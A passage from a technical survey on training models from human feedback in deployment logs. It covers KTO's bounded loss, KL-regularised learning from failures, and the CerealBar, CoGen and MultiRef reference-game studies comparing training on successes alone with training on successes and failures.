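Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses responses that people have individually marked as desirable or undesirable, so it suits deployment logs. Ethayarajh and colleagues based it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point and become less sensitive to differences further from it.

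KTO measures how much more probable a response has become since training began:

*ρ* = log[P(*a* | *x*; θ) / P_ref(*a* | *x*)],

where P_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. It then subtracts a reference point *z*₀, which estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from that copy. (In practice, the estimate comes from pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch.) The logistic function σ, which rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1, turns the result into a value:

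λ_D · σ(β(*ρ* − *z*₀)) for a desirable response,

λ_U · σ(β(*z*₀ − *ρ*)) for an undesirable one.

Training maximises the average value. The constant β sets how quickly the curve flattens, and λ_D and λ_U set the weights of desirable and undesirable responses. Because σ lies between 0 and 1, an undesirable response contributes at most λ_U. It already contributes half of λ_U at the start of training, when *ρ* and *z*₀ are both 0. Lowering its probability from one in a million to one in a trillion can therefore no longer outweigh everything else.

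Ethayarajh and colleagues tested how much this limit matters by replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line, which makes the loss unlimited again. After one pass through the data, accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, was 6.1 instead of 52.6 percent. On school mathematics problems it was 42.0 instead of 53.5 percent. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was only 1.3 points lower, so testing on MMLU alone could miss the damage.

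They also recommend setting the weights λ_D and λ_U so that all desirable responses together count 1 to 1.5 times as much as all undesirable ones. In a log with ten failures per success, each success would then count 10 to 15 times as much as each failure. With such weights, they could discard 90 percent of the desirable responses and still outperform DPO. A small number of successes can therefore be enough when failures accompany them, but the test did not separately measure what the failures contributed. Its data came from annotators' comparisons of paired responses, and the rejected response in each pair was treated as undesirable.

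The size of a KTO update is proportional to βσ(1 − σ), with σ evaluated at β(*ρ* − *z*₀). As a failure becomes less probable, this update shrinks much more slowly than one with the inverse propensity weight. At the common setting β = 0.1, and with *z*₀ at 0, the failure must become about 45 million times less probable before the KTO update halves. At β = 0.5, a factor of 34 is enough. The probability of a long text can easily change by factors this large. But for a choice among ten pictures, KTO at the common setting limits the total loss while still pushing the failure's probability down at almost full strength long after the model has stopped choosing it.

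Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a different limit. In *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (2024), they keep the plain log-probability for failures and add a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

−β · Σ P_ref(*a* | *x*) · log[P_ref(*a* | *x*) / P(*a* | *x*; θ)], summed over all responses.

This sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It goes to infinity as the trained model's probability of any response the reference model could give goes to 0, so a large enough β stops the failure term from pushing that probability all the way to 0. In the paper's experiments, training on failures needed the divergence term, but training on successes did not.

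In the ten-picture example, with one failed first guess and β = 1/0.60, the objective is best when the first guess has probability 0, the second 0.75 and each of the others 0.031. Ruling out the first guess and keeping the relative probabilities of the other pictures gives exactly this result. A smaller β makes the objective unbounded again, and a larger one leaves some probability on the rejected picture. A developer must therefore tune β, and the right value differs between contexts because it depends on how often the reference model fails in each.

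### Wrong labels and missing answers

None of these corrections distinguishes a deserved −1 from an undeserved one, and the inverse propensity weight can make an undeserved penalty larger. Suppose the model picked the right picture with probability 0.3 and the person rejected it by mistake. Other examples later teach the model to pick it with probability 0.9. The weight is then 0.9/0.3 = 3, so the mistaken penalty counts three times as much after the model has learned the right answer. Capping the weight at 1 prevents the increase, but the mistaken penalty still applies at its original size.

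Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO gives some protection against wrong labels. If other examples keep making a response marked undesirable more probable, its update shrinks, and such examples may be mislabelled. They acknowledge that KTO could ignore correct but difficult examples for the same reason. The protection also comes late, since the update is strongest at the start of training, before other examples have provided any evidence against the label. In the picture game, the protection is negligible. A response that starts with a probability of 0.3 can become at most 3.3 times as probable, which at β = 0.1 reduces its update by less than 1 percent.

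Wang and colleagues note that an objective for failures "specifies no learning target", and limiting the loss doesn't supply the right answer either. Suppose the right answer is the rabbit, one of the eight pictures with a probability of 0.0125. Five plain penalties on the bird, all correct, reduce the rabbit's probability to 0.0018. With the inverse propensity weight it falls to 0.0098, and with the best setting of the Kullback-Leibler term it rises to 0.031. Even then, the model picks its second guess three times out of four.

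Further rounds can correct this, because the model will try its second guess and receive a −1 for that too. With ten pictures to choose from, the model fails at most nine times before it finds the right one, and each failure affects a user. But when the model writes free text, it can keep producing new wrong sentences indefinitely.

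## A card-collecting game: two deployments in which failures helped

Despite these problems, failures improved training in two early deployments. Both used CerealBar, a video game in which one player writes instructions and the other carries them out. The model wrote the instructions in the first study and followed them in the second. In both studies, a model trained only on positive feedback did worse than one trained on all feedback. Yoav Artzi worked on both studies and on a later deployment in which Chen and colleagues found the opposite.

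### The game

*Executing Instructions in Situated Collaborative Interactions* (Suhr, Yan and colleagues, 2019) introduced CerealBar, a game in which a leader and a follower collect cards as they move through a three-dimensional landscape with trees, ponds and houses. Each card shows one or more coloured shapes. Three cards form a valid set if no two of them share a colour, shape or number, as with one red square, two yellow hearts and three green stars.

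Players select a card by stepping on it and deselect it by stepping on it again. They earn a point when a valid set and no other card is selected, so a single wrong card blocks the point until someone walks back and deselects it.

The leader sees the whole map, decides which cards to collect next and types instructions. The follower sees only what is straight ahead and cannot reply. But the follower can take ten steps per turn and the leader only five, so a leader who wants a high score has to delegate. Each player starts with six turns, and each completed set adds more, though fewer as the game goes on. Pairs who understand each other play longer and so produce more data.

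Suhr and colleagues kept 1,202 games between two people, containing 23,979 instructions. The follower they trained on these games averaged 6.2 points per game with human leaders, while two people playing together averaged 12.7. Both later studies trained their first model on part of this collection.

### From an execution to a training example

In *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior*, Kojima, Suhr and Artzi made the model the leader. A fixed planning program chose the cards and worked out the shortest paths to them. The model then wrote instructions for the follower's part of the plan. Mechanical Turk workers played the follower and never saw the plan.

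After carrying out an instruction or giving up on it, the worker saw the map from above with their own path marked. They then answered two yes-or-no questions. The first was whether they had followed every part of the instruction and found everything in it correct. The second was whether the instruction was grammatical and well written.

Kojima and colleagues used three rules to turn the path and the answers into training examples. If either answer is no, the instruction becomes a negative example for the original plan. If both are yes, the instruction becomes a positive example for the path the person took, and also for the plan if the path matches it. A path matches if the person selected the right cards, wherever they ended up standing.

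| Person's answers | Did the path match the plan? | Examples added |
|---|---|---|
| At least one no | Yes or no | Instruction with the plan, −1 |
| Both yes | No | Instruction with the person's path, +1 |
| Both yes | Yes | Instruction with the person's path, +1, and instruction with the plan, +1 |

The middle row covers misunderstandings. Suppose there are two black hearts on the map and the plan leads to the one straight ahead, but the model writes "grab the black heart to your left". The person takes the heart on the left, sees nothing wrong and answers yes twice. The instruction failed to communicate the plan, but it accurately describes what the person did. Kojima and colleagues therefore store it with the person's path in place of the plan and give it a reward of +1. In a talk about the study, *Continual Learning for Grounded Language Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior*,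 Kojima, Suhr and Artzi (2021) explain that an instruction that represents the plan badly may still represent the execution well.

The sentence correctly describes the path the person took, although that path doesn't show how the model should have described the original plan. The model can learn from the path and the sentence as a pair by ordinary supervised training, and what it learns about "left" will help the next time a plan leads left. This example adds no −1 to the data, even though the person went to the wrong card.

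If there had been no black heart on the left, the person would presumably have answered no to the first question, and the sentence would have become a negative example for the original plan. Kojima and colleagues could also have made a second negative example by pairing the sentence with the path the person took before giving up. They chose not to because such paths tend to be arbitrary. Someone who cannot make sense of an instruction may wander off in any direction, and the model would have been unlikely to write that instruction for that path. A negative example is meant to suppress something the model is likely to do, so this one would have had little to suppress.

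The rules depend on followers judging their own execution well. If a follower is told to take the red heart, takes a red square and still answers yes, the model learns from the second rule to call a red square a heart. Kojima and colleagues suggest modelling each follower's quality, so that data from poor followers counts for less, but they leave this for later work.

One deployed variant gives some idea of how much the rules contributed. It ignored both questions and treated an instruction as a positive example if the person completed the plan and as a negative one otherwise. Misunderstandings therefore counted as failures and no longer produced successes. People completed about as many tasks with this system as with the full one, although they said less often that the instructions were correct. So turning misunderstandings into successes was not essential for task completion. This makes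 some sense, because an instruction that sends someone to the wrong heart is a bad instruction for that plan, even if the person is content with it.

### Fourteen rounds of writing instructions

The first model learned from 360 of the recorded games between people. Over the next 14 rounds it wrote 27,031 instructions in 1,445 games, at a total cost of $2,895. The share of instructions that people carried out as planned rose from 44.7 to 79.3 percent, and the average score per game rose from 4.5 to 10.4 points. People said an instruction was entirely correct 47.9 percent of the time in the first round and 78.6 percent in the last.

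Some of this improvement could have come from workers getting better, over weeks of play, at guessing what a clumsy instruction means. To check, Kojima and colleagues brought back the first model in round 14 and randomly assigned games to the old and new models, without telling the workers which one they had. People completed 45.1 percent of the old model's tasks, almost the same as at the start, so their learning explains almost none of the gain. A third model in the same test, trained on the original data for as many steps as the final model, reached 49.6 percent, which rules out longer training as the main explanation.

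Progress was uneven. In the first round, people completed only 1.6 percent of the plans that required three cards. The recorded games contained few such examples because human leaders seldom asked for three cards at once. The planner did so in 7.9 percent of cases. At the study's average of about 1,900 instructions per round, that is roughly 150 three-card plans, with two or three successes in the first round. The completion rate rose slowly until about round eight and reached 32.9 percent by the end. Kojima and colleagues describe an accelerating effect, in which a better model produces more successes on hard plans and so has more to learn from in the next round.

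A high overall success rate can hide this weakness of learning from successes. The second rule may reduce it a little, because someone who follows a muddled three-card instruction and picks up two cards can still provide a positive example for a two-card plan.

### Successes alone, and a shrinking vocabulary

To compare designs, Kojima and colleagues ran a separate experiment with five systems deployed at the same time over seven rounds, each trained only on its own games. The experiment produced 63,189 instructions and cost $7,165. The five systems were the full system, a variant that dropped every negative example, the variant that ignored the questions, one that used a single model instead of a group of four, and one that continued training from the previous round's weights.

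Four of the five systems improved about equally in task completion. The positive-only system did slightly worse. It also lost vocabulary faster, and its instructions shortened faster.

All versions of the model lost some vocabulary over time. Kojima and colleagues think this may be because the model's own sentences make up a growing share of its training data, which reinforces the words it already uses most. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 adds to this, because it squares the probability of each possible next word and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model assigns "grab" a probability of 60 percent and "collect" 40 percent, and both work equally well. In the first round it writes "grab" 69 percent of the time. If the next model learned exactly these proportions, it would write "grab" 84 percent of the time, and the one after that 96 percent. Since the real system also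 kept training on the human games and on all earlier rounds, the drift would be slower, but in the same direction.

Filtering for success doesn't stop this, because both words pass the filter equally often. It is less clear why negative examples slow it down. Kojima and colleagues suggest that they make the model's choices more uniform, but as the previous section showed, this is true only under some conditions. The weight on negative examples may also play a part. It had no upper limit in this study, so if a phrase had sometimes failed, training would push against it more strongly as it took over.

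A smaller vocabulary is not bad in itself. Much of the loss came from the model no longer using phrases that did not fit the scene, such as references to irrelevant or absent landmarks. People who play reference games together also shorten their descriptions over time. But the model began to leave out details that people needed. In a sample of 100 faulty instructions from the first round, 8 were too vague, compared with 26 in a sample from the last round. Faulty instructions fell from 68.5 to 26.8 percent of the total over that time, but judging by these samples, the share of all instructions that were too vague rose slightly, from about 5 to 7 percent.

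The reward may have encouraged this vagueness. If the model doesn't mention the pond next to a card, the person may look around and find the card anyway. The vague instruction then gets the same +1 as a precise one. Training on failures doesn't correct such rewards, because the log records these interactions as successes. It can offset some of them only when the same kind of omission causes another person to fail.

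The variant that continued from earlier weights did as well as the full system and seemed to keep a more stable vocabulary, so negative examples are not the only remedy for vocabulary loss.

The experiment did not include a system trained on negative examples without the inverse propensity weight, because Kojima and colleagues had already found such a system largely unusable. So the slight advantage of using failures applies only when they are weighted. Training on successes alone would have worked much better than adding unweighted failures.

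### Assigning button presses to actions

Suhr and Artzi reversed the roles, so people led and the model followed. Leaders could press a button for approval or disapproval as they watched the follower move. The model chose among five actions: forward, backward, turn left, turn right and stop. Leaders could also reboot the follower if it was going badly wrong. A reboot ended the current instruction, deleted any that were waiting and counted as one more negative signal.

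A press doesn't show which action it is about, so Suhr and Artzi inferred the action from the time of the press. They subtracted 0.2 seconds to allow for human reaction time and assigned the press to the action under way at that moment. Suppose the follower starts to turn left at 0 seconds and starts to walk forward at 1 second. A disapproval at 1.1 seconds is moved back to 0.9 seconds, so it applies to the turn. Without the correction, the model would learn that walking forward was the mistake.

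Someone could press several times during one action. The reward was +1 if approvals outnumbered disapprovals and −1 if disapprovals outnumbered approvals. If there was a tie or no press, the action received no reward and did not become a training example.

This gave a reward to only 63.1 percent of actions, partly because people often wait to see where the follower is heading before they judge it. Suhr and Artzi therefore gave each action without a reward the reward of the next action that had one, if that action came within eight steps. For example, if the follower turned, walked forward four times and received an approval on the last step, the turn and the first three steps also received +1.

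They made some exceptions. A disapproval of the stop action did not pass back to earlier steps, which makes sense because stopping in the wrong place does not mean those steps were wrong. If the follower stepped on a card and received a disapproval, they deleted all the later actions in that instruction from the training data. They also deleted an approved action if it completed an invalid set of cards, since the rules of the game contradicted the approval.

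With these rules, 82.2 percent of actions had a reward. Suhr and Artzi checked the actions and feedback for 100 instructions by hand and found that about 7 percent of the rewards were wrong. This error rate was no higher than before they passed rewards backwards.

Suhr and Artzi used the same kind of policy gradient as in the earlier study, but they applied the weight to the successes from deployment as well as to the failures. They also capped the weight at 1 to prevent overfitting to the successes.

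### Eleven rounds of following instructions

The main experiment ran for 11 rounds, with 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions, and cost $15,944. Nobody had recorded the right path for these new instructions, so workers judged a sample of about 800 per round. Any instruction that ended in a reboot counted as a failure. Accuracy rose from 66.7 to 82.1 percent, mostly in the first six rounds. The share of actions people approved of rose from 44.9 to 60.3 percent, and the share they disapproved of fell from 10.1 to 4.7 percent.

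User adaptation mattered more here than in the earlier study. After the experiment, Suhr and Artzi deployed the first and last models side by side. The first model scored 70.4 percent, up from its original 66.7, although it had not changed. The last model scored 83.6. Users' learning thus accounts for 3.7 points of the total gain of 16.9, or a little over a fifth, and training accounts for the other 13.2.

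Leaders can adapt in more ways than followers can, because they choose what to ask for. Over the rounds, they asked for several cards at once less often (3.7 percent of instructions, down from 6.5) and mentioned landmarks less often. If Suhr and Artzi had only compared first-round and last-round accuracy, they would have credited the model with the effect of these easier instructions. They also tested the models on the recorded games between people, where users cannot adapt. On those games, a measure that combines selecting the right cards with stopping near the right place rose from 39.7 to a peak of 46.4.

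### What happened without the negatives

A second experiment compared five versions over five rounds, with 200 games per version in each round. The first used the same method as the main experiment. The second did not pass rewards backwards, and the third discarded all negative feedback, including reboots. The fourth started from about a quarter of the recorded human data. The fifth learned only from recorded games between people and received more of them each round.

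The version without negatives kept up with the main method until around the third round, then began to fall behind. In the fourth round it reached 76.8 percent accuracy, compared with 81.0 percent for the main method. Its users also approved less often, disapproved more often and rebooted it more often. Passing rewards backwards made less difference. The version that did not do this had 78.1 percent accuracy in the third round, compared with 80.3 percent for the main method, but it soon caught up. The amount of human data at the start mattered much more. The version that started with about a quarter of the data began at 34.8 percent, compared with 70.6 percent for the others, and had reached only 64.2 percent after five rounds.

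The update rule could explain why the gap appears late and grows as the model improves. The more probable a response already is, the less a success changes the model. Once the model is confident and usually right, most successes therefore have little effect, while disapprovals concern the actions it still gets wrong. Suhr and Artzi did not test this explanation.

Part of the gap may instead arise because Suhr and Artzi discarded the negative feedback before passing rewards backwards. Suppose the follower takes a wrong turn and receives a disapproval, then corrects itself and receives an approval three steps later. In the main method, the wrong turn keeps its −1. In the version without negatives, the wrong turn has no reward of its own, so it takes on the reward from the later approval and becomes a positive example. Discarding the disapprovals first also disables the rule that deletes everything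 after a disapproved card.

This version could therefore imitate some failures instead of leaving them all out, and Suhr and Artzi do not report how many. It reasonably simulates a system that has only an approval button, where the absence of approval is ambiguous. The comparison probably makes positive-only training look worse than it would be for a developer who can see the disapprovals and drops those actions.

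### Why failures helped in this game

With only five possible actions, a failure contains a fair amount of information. If all five are equally likely to be right, a success carries log₂(5) = 2.32 bits and a failure carries log₂(5/4) = 0.32, about a seventh as much. In a choice among ten pictures, a failure carries only about a twentieth as much as a success. The follower often has even fewer sensible options, because after a wrong left turn the main alternatives are to go straight on or turn right.

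The model that wrote instructions had no such advantage, since there are countless wrong sentences for every plan. If the number of options matters, failures should have helped it less, and they did. Dropping them lowered the follower's performance by about four points in one round but made only a slight difference to task completion for the writer. The two experiments also differ in many other ways, so they can't establish the cause, but their results are consistent with the calculation.

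The timing of the rewards also helped. The writer received one reward for a whole sentence, whereas the follower received rewards action by action. A person could approve of three steps, disapprove of the next turn, and approve again once the follower was back on course. The −1 then reduced the probability of the mistaken turn or an action close to it.

The 7 percent error rate is an average over all rewards, most of which were positive, so it doesn't show that disapprovals were 93 percent reliable. Suhr and Artzi did not publish separate rates for approvals and disapprovals. In the first round, people disapproved of 10.1 percent of actions and approved of 44.9 percent, so about 18 percent of the feedback was negative. If every wrong reward had been a negative one, 38 percent of the negative rewards would have been wrong. In the last round, only about 7 percent of the feedback was negative,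 so in the same worst case nearly all of it would have been wrong. The real error rate for disapprovals is surely much lower, since people also approve of mistakes.

Two features of the game still made undeserved negatives less likely. Leaders could see the follower's every move, so they did not have to infer what it had done from the final result. And in the first study, people judged whether the instruction matched what they saw, which separates a bad instruction from a good one that led to the wrong card. The game removed a few of the causes of ambiguous feedback described earlier but left others. Badly written instructions accounted for more than a third of the cards that the follower still missed at the end of the main experiment, and a leader who disapproves in such a case is penalising the model for the leader's own mistake.

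Each variant in both studies went through its series of rounds only once, and chance can affect a whole series because every model generates the data for the next. The published margins of about one point around the follower study's accuracies reflect the sampling of instructions to judge and do not account for variation between series. In the first study's long experiment, models trained on the same data in the same round differed by up to 13 percent in task completion. Both studies deployed groups of models to even out such differences, but the positive-only writer's slight disadvantage could still be due to chance. The follower's gap is better supported because the approvals, disapprovals and reboots are all consistent with it, although it stood out most in the fourth round.

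Users of the version without negatives could still press the disapproval button, and nobody told them that their disapprovals would be discarded. Some may have relied on it to steer the follower. With only an approval button, people might have approved more often or more carefully, which would have given positive-only training better data. Suhr and Artzi leave this comparison for future work.

The 108 workers who qualified were told to give at least a few feedback signals per instruction. To earn the higher rate of pay, they had to give feedback on more than 75 percent of their instructions. They also earned more for every point they scored, so a better follower would increase their pay.

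## A model that both describes and picks pictures: which feedback can be reused

The models in the card game either wrote instructions or followed them. CoGen, the system that Gul and Artzi deployed in one-turn reference games, uses a single model both to describe pictures and to pick them from descriptions. A game in which the model describes a picture can therefore also train it to understand descriptions, and a game in which it picks a picture can train it to write them. Gul and Artzi train each role on its own successes and failures, but they reuse only the successes to train the other role.

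### One model in two roles

CoGen is a fine-tuned version of IDEFICS2, an openly available model with eight billion parameters that takes text and images as input. The prompt determines whether the model acts as listener or speaker. As the listener, it receives ten tangrams and a person's description, and assigns each picture a probability. As the speaker, it receives ten tangrams and the number of the target, and writes a description. Each set consists of three groups of look-alikes, which makes the games harder.

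In each of the four rounds, people played with several versions of the system. Each version played 2,000 games per role in the first round and 500 more per role in each later round. A person in the listener's role had 15 seconds to choose a picture after the description arrived. If the choice was wrong, that picture flashed red, but Gul and Artzi did not reveal the target, so that people would adapt less to the models.

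Suppose the target is picture C, the model writes "person with raised foot", and the person picks C. This game produces two training examples with a reward of +1. One trains the speaker to describe C in these words, and the other trains the listener to pick C when given them. Likewise, if a person writes "swan facing right" and the model picks the intended picture, the speaker learns a new way to describe that picture.

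### What a failed description could teach

Suppose the model describes picture 3 and the person picks picture 7. The speaker receives a reward of −1 for this description of picture 3. A developer who also wants to train the listener on this game could label the description as not meaning picture 3, or as meaning picture 7. Whether these labels are right depends on why the game failed.

| What happened | Speaker: do not say this about 3 | Listener: this does not mean 3 | Listener: this means 7 |
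|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits 7 but not 3 | Right | Right | Right |
| The description fits no picture, so the person guessed | Right | Right | Wrong |
| The description fits 3 and 7 equally well | Right | Misleading | Incomplete |
| The description fits only 3, but the person slipped | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The two roles differ most when the description is ambiguous. Suppose pictures 3 and 7 both look like birds and the model writes "bird" for picture 3. The −1 is appropriate for the speaker, because the description should have distinguished the two pictures. But "bird" is still a correct description of picture 3. If a person later uses the word for that picture in a set without other birds, a listener trained on the −1 will be less likely to pick it.

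Gul and Artzi give a similar reason for not sharing failures. The listener's task is essentially classification, so a −1 on picture 3 implies that the description is valid for one of the others, even if the description was only ambiguous or the person made a mistake. They call this a misleading signal and report that it did not help in pilot studies. The −1 also does not favour picture 7 over the eight remaining pictures.

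Whether a failure is used to train the speaker or the listener can change how often the training is mistaken. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model writes 1,000 descriptions, of which 600 fit only the target, 200 fit the target and one other picture equally well, and 200 fit only another picture. People slip on 60 of the 600 clear descriptions, split evenly on the ambiguous ones, and choose the other picture for the last 200. This gives 640 successes and 360 failures. Penalising the speaker is a mistake for the 60 slips, or 17 percent of the failures. Teaching the listener that the description does not mean the target is a mistake for the slips and also for the 100 ambiguous descriptions that led people to the other picture, or 44 percent of the failures.

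The label "this means 7" does better in this example because it is false only for the 60 slips, though it is incomplete for the 100 ambiguous descriptions. It would do worse if many descriptions matched none of the pictures and people had to guess. Gul and Artzi discuss only the penalty and do not say whether they tried using the person's pick as a positive label.

Successes are safer to share. In the example, a success never pairs a description with a picture it doesn't fit, although 100 of the 640 successful descriptions fit another picture equally well. Even without the speaker's failures, the listener gets evidence about what a description does not mean, because learning from a success that it means picture 3 lowers the probabilities of the other nine pictures.

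### Which failures CoGen uses

Within a role, CoGen trains on every failure with a reward of −1 and the inverse propensity weight. Gul and Artzi cap this weight at 5, because in pilot experiments it occasionally became very large early in training. In the main experiment, the cap affected 2 to 3 percent of the speaker's failures during the first pass through the data, and fewer after that.

When the two roles share examples, they exclude each role's failures from the other's training data. Their published code is consistent with this, since the command that trains the full system uses the settings "no_neg_gen" for the listener's data and "no_neg_comp" for the speaker's. According to the instructions, these settings control which examples the two tasks share, and systems without sharing omit them. The settings therefore don't remove failures from the training data of the role in which they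 occurred.

The argument about misleading labels applies only when the listener is trained on the speaker's failures, not when the speaker is trained on the listener's. Suppose a person describes picture 3 and the model, as the listener, picks picture 7. Training the speaker on this failure would teach it not to describe picture 7 in the person's words. That lesson is usually right, since the person could see both pictures and chose those words for picture 3. But it teaches the speaker little, because it rules out only one sentence, which the speaker may never have been likely to write.

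The person's description of picture 3 is the more useful information in such a game. The game software assigned the target, so the researchers could have paired that picture with the description and trained both roles on the pair as a demonstration. Instead, they use only the model's own choices and the rewards for them, which is closer to what a system in ordinary use would have.

### Four versions of the system

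The full system also combines the two roles in a second way, which Gul and Artzi call joint inference. When the model is the listener, it also calculates the probability that it would, as the speaker, use the given words for each picture. Gul and Artzi's poster gives an example with four pictures and the description "the swimming swan". The listener alone gives picture A a probability of 0.25 and picture D 0.35, so it would wrongly pick D. The speaker's probability of using these words is 0.45 for A and 0.25 for D. Multiplying the two probabilities for each picture gives 0.1125 for A and 0.0875 for D, so the model picks A.

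When the model is the speaker, it writes ten candidate descriptions and uses the one that makes its own listener most confident in picking the target. Training the listener on a wrong label can therefore affect the speaker too. If the listener wrongly learns that "bird" does not mean picture 3, the speaker will tend to reject "bird" as a description of that picture.

Gul and Artzi compared the full system with a version without data sharing, a version without joint inference, and a baseline with neither. The table shows how often each picked the right picture from a person's description. The last column is an estimate for a fifth round, which they obtained by training on all the data and testing on descriptions from the fourth round.

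| Version | Shares successes | Joint inference | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 5, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | 53.3% | 72.8% | 76.8% |
| Without joint inference | Yes | No | 42.6% | 66.9% | 68.3% |
| Without data sharing | No | Yes | 53.3% | 64.7% | 65.9% |
| Baseline | No | No | 42.6% | 58.0% | 64.3% |

Sharing had no effect in the first round, because there was nothing to share yet. By the fourth round it added about 8 points with joint inference and 9 without. The speaker also improved. People found the right picture from the full system's descriptions 52.0 percent of the time in the first round and 78.1 percent in the fourth, while the baseline rose from 48.5 to 61.0 percent. To check whether users had adapted, Gul and Artzi redeployed the first full model in the last round. Its accuracy had risen by only 0.4 points as the listener and 2.6 as the speaker.

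Sharing helps more than you would expect from the number of extra examples. In the second round, the full system picked the right picture 65.2 percent of the time after training on 2,000 games per role, plus about 1,000 successes from the other role. The version without sharing needed 7,500 games per role to reach 64.7 percent. One possible reason is that sharing gives the speaker human descriptions to learn from, and the listener uses the speaker during joint inference.

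These comparisons do not measure the value of failures, because all four versions train on failures within each role and none shares them between roles. The only evidence against sharing failures is the remark about pilot studies, for which Gul and Artzi give no figures. Even if sharing them did not help, it was not necessarily harmful. Gul and Artzi also did not deploy a version that dropped failures within a role, so CoGen does not test positive-only training.

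### Learning from human descriptions

Sharing also made the model's language more like people's. The baseline's speaker learned from the initial games between people and from its own sentences, but not from the descriptions people wrote when the model was the listener. With sharing, each human description that leads the model to pick the right picture becomes an example for the speaker.

Every version's vocabulary shrank over time, but the full system's shrank the least. Gul and Artzi also compared the models' descriptions with human ones using MAUVE, an automatic measure of how similar two collections of text are. By this measure, the full system's descriptions became more like human ones over the four rounds, while the baseline's became less like them. Descriptions got shorter in all versions, as they did in games between two people.

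A good speaker should also describe the same tangram differently depending on the other pictures in the set, giving more detail about a bird, for example, when another bird is present. The baseline largely stopped varying its descriptions this way, while the versions with joint inference kept much more variety. Gul and Artzi caution that this variety is only a rough measure of whether a speaker takes the other pictures into account.

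Gul and Artzi's baseline trained on penalties and still lost much of its vocabulary, although Kojima and colleagues had suggested that penalties keep a model's word choice varied. Penalties may have slowed the loss, but Gul and Artzi could not have detected this without a version trained without them. Human sentences were clearly more effective at preserving vocabulary.

However, sharing only successes limits which human sentences the speaker receives. In the first round, the full system interpreted 53 percent of the descriptions correctly, so about 1,070 of 2,000 reached the speaker's training data. The other 930 or so may have been good descriptions that the model could not yet interpret. They probably contain more unfamiliar words, so the rule may exclude some of the language the speaker could learn most from.

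### Other ways to use a failed description

Tang and colleagues tested using the person's pick as a label, although they trained only a speaker. In their game with three balls, a model wrote 200 descriptions and three people responded to each. Training only on the successes raised the model's success rate with human listeners from 59.7 to 65.6 percent on 195 validation scenes. Training on each description as if it correctly described the ball the person picked gave 66.0 percent, which is too small a difference from 65.6 to matter.

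The best method reached 69.2 percent. After a failure, it rewarded the model for making the description more probable for the ball the person picked than for the intended ball. This assumes only that the description fits the chosen ball better than the intended one, not that it fits the chosen ball well. The method's advantage over training on successes alone was statistically significant, so failed descriptions can be useful. But another method that also raised the description's probability for the chosen ball and lowered it for the intended one reached only 62.1 percent, so the training objective matters as much as the label. The best method also shortened descriptions from 61 to 16 tokens on average, which may explain part of its gain.

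*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* trains a speaker model by comparing descriptions of the same picture. The speaker writes four descriptions, a listener model responds to each, and the speaker is trained to favor the shortest successful description over every longer or failed one. A failed description counts only as worse than one that worked, so training does not require interpreting the failure. Logs of games with people seldom allow this comparison.

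Other designs are meant to show why a description failed. In the simulated games of *Computational Language Acquisition with Theory of Mind* (2023), the listener can decline to choose if it is too unsure. The speaker receives −1 for a wrong pick but a smaller penalty if the listener declines, so it is penalized more for misleading descriptions than for unclear ones. In CoGen, by contrast, a person who is unsure has to guess before time runs out, and a wrong guess counts the same as any other failure.

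In *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019) avoid the problem by leaving their speaker unchanged after a wrong pick. Their model adapts to one partner during a game, and its descriptions become much shorter while accuracy stays high. They did not compare this with a speaker that also learned from failures.

A person's gaze could provide more evidence. Someone who looks at picture 3 before settling on 7 may have found the description ambiguous, while someone who never looks at 3 was probably misled. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, trained a speaker with a model that estimates where a listener would look after each word. One of their rewards credits a description if the estimated gaze reaches the target at any point, even if it then moves elsewhere. Training with this reward raised the rate at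 which people found the target from 75.2 to 80.0 percent and shortened descriptions from 15.4 to 9.5 words. A reward based only on whether a listener model without gaze found the target raised the rate to 86.0 percent, but lengthened descriptions to 18.1 words. The gaze model learned only from recordings in which people had found the right object, so its estimates may be least reliable for descriptions that fail.

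## Selecting pictures over several turns: the deployment in which successes alone did best

Gul and Artzi never deployed a version of CoGen trained without failures, but both later worked with Chen and colleagues on a deployment that included this comparison. It used the same base model, IDEFICS2, and the same collection of tangrams, now in the longer game in which a person guides the model to a rabbit. Chen and colleagues presented the results in 2025 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. Models trained without failures did best in this game, although in the card game they had done worse than models trained on everything.

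### A game without verdicts

In the game Chen and colleagues call MultiRef, a person sees ten tangrams and knows which three to five are the targets. The model sees the same pictures in a different order. Only the person can write, and only the model can select or deselect pictures. They win as soon as the selected pictures are exactly the targets, and lose if that hasn't happened after ten turns each. Chen and colleagues call their training method RESPECT because it goes back over finished games and uses the person's words to estimate how well each action went.

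In one game, the person wrote "yes, pick the thin person with a triangle head", the model selected picture A, and the person then wrote "yes, pick the house with chimney". After the game, the feedback decoder received the last two exchanges to classify the final message as positive or negative feedback. It output "Positive", so the action "Select A" became a training example with a reward of +1.

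The context of that example ends with the request for the thin person. It leaves out the message about the house because the model had not yet seen that message when it acted. The message is used as evidence for the example's label, and then as the instruction for the next action.

Chen and colleagues used the original IDEFICS2 as the decoder rather than the fine-tuned version, because training on one narrow game could have damaged the model's general knowledge of language. They left out earlier history because it seemed to distract the decoder. The prompt contained the letters of the selected pictures but not the pictures.

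The method relies on reactions being easier to understand than descriptions. After "no, not that one", anyone can tell that the model failed, even without knowing which tangram looks like a J. When three human annotators rated the same turns, they agreed 93 percent of the time on whether the person was satisfied, but all three agreed on the intended action only 65 percent of the time.

The person doesn't react to the last action of a game, so training leaves out the winning action, even though it was certainly right. In one example, the person asks for a shape that looks like a J, rejects two picks and finally writes only "try again". The model then finds the J and wins, but the log has no reward for that pick. Chen and colleagues could have taken a reward from the result of the game, but they wanted to learn from the conversation alone.

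### Six ways to use the reactions

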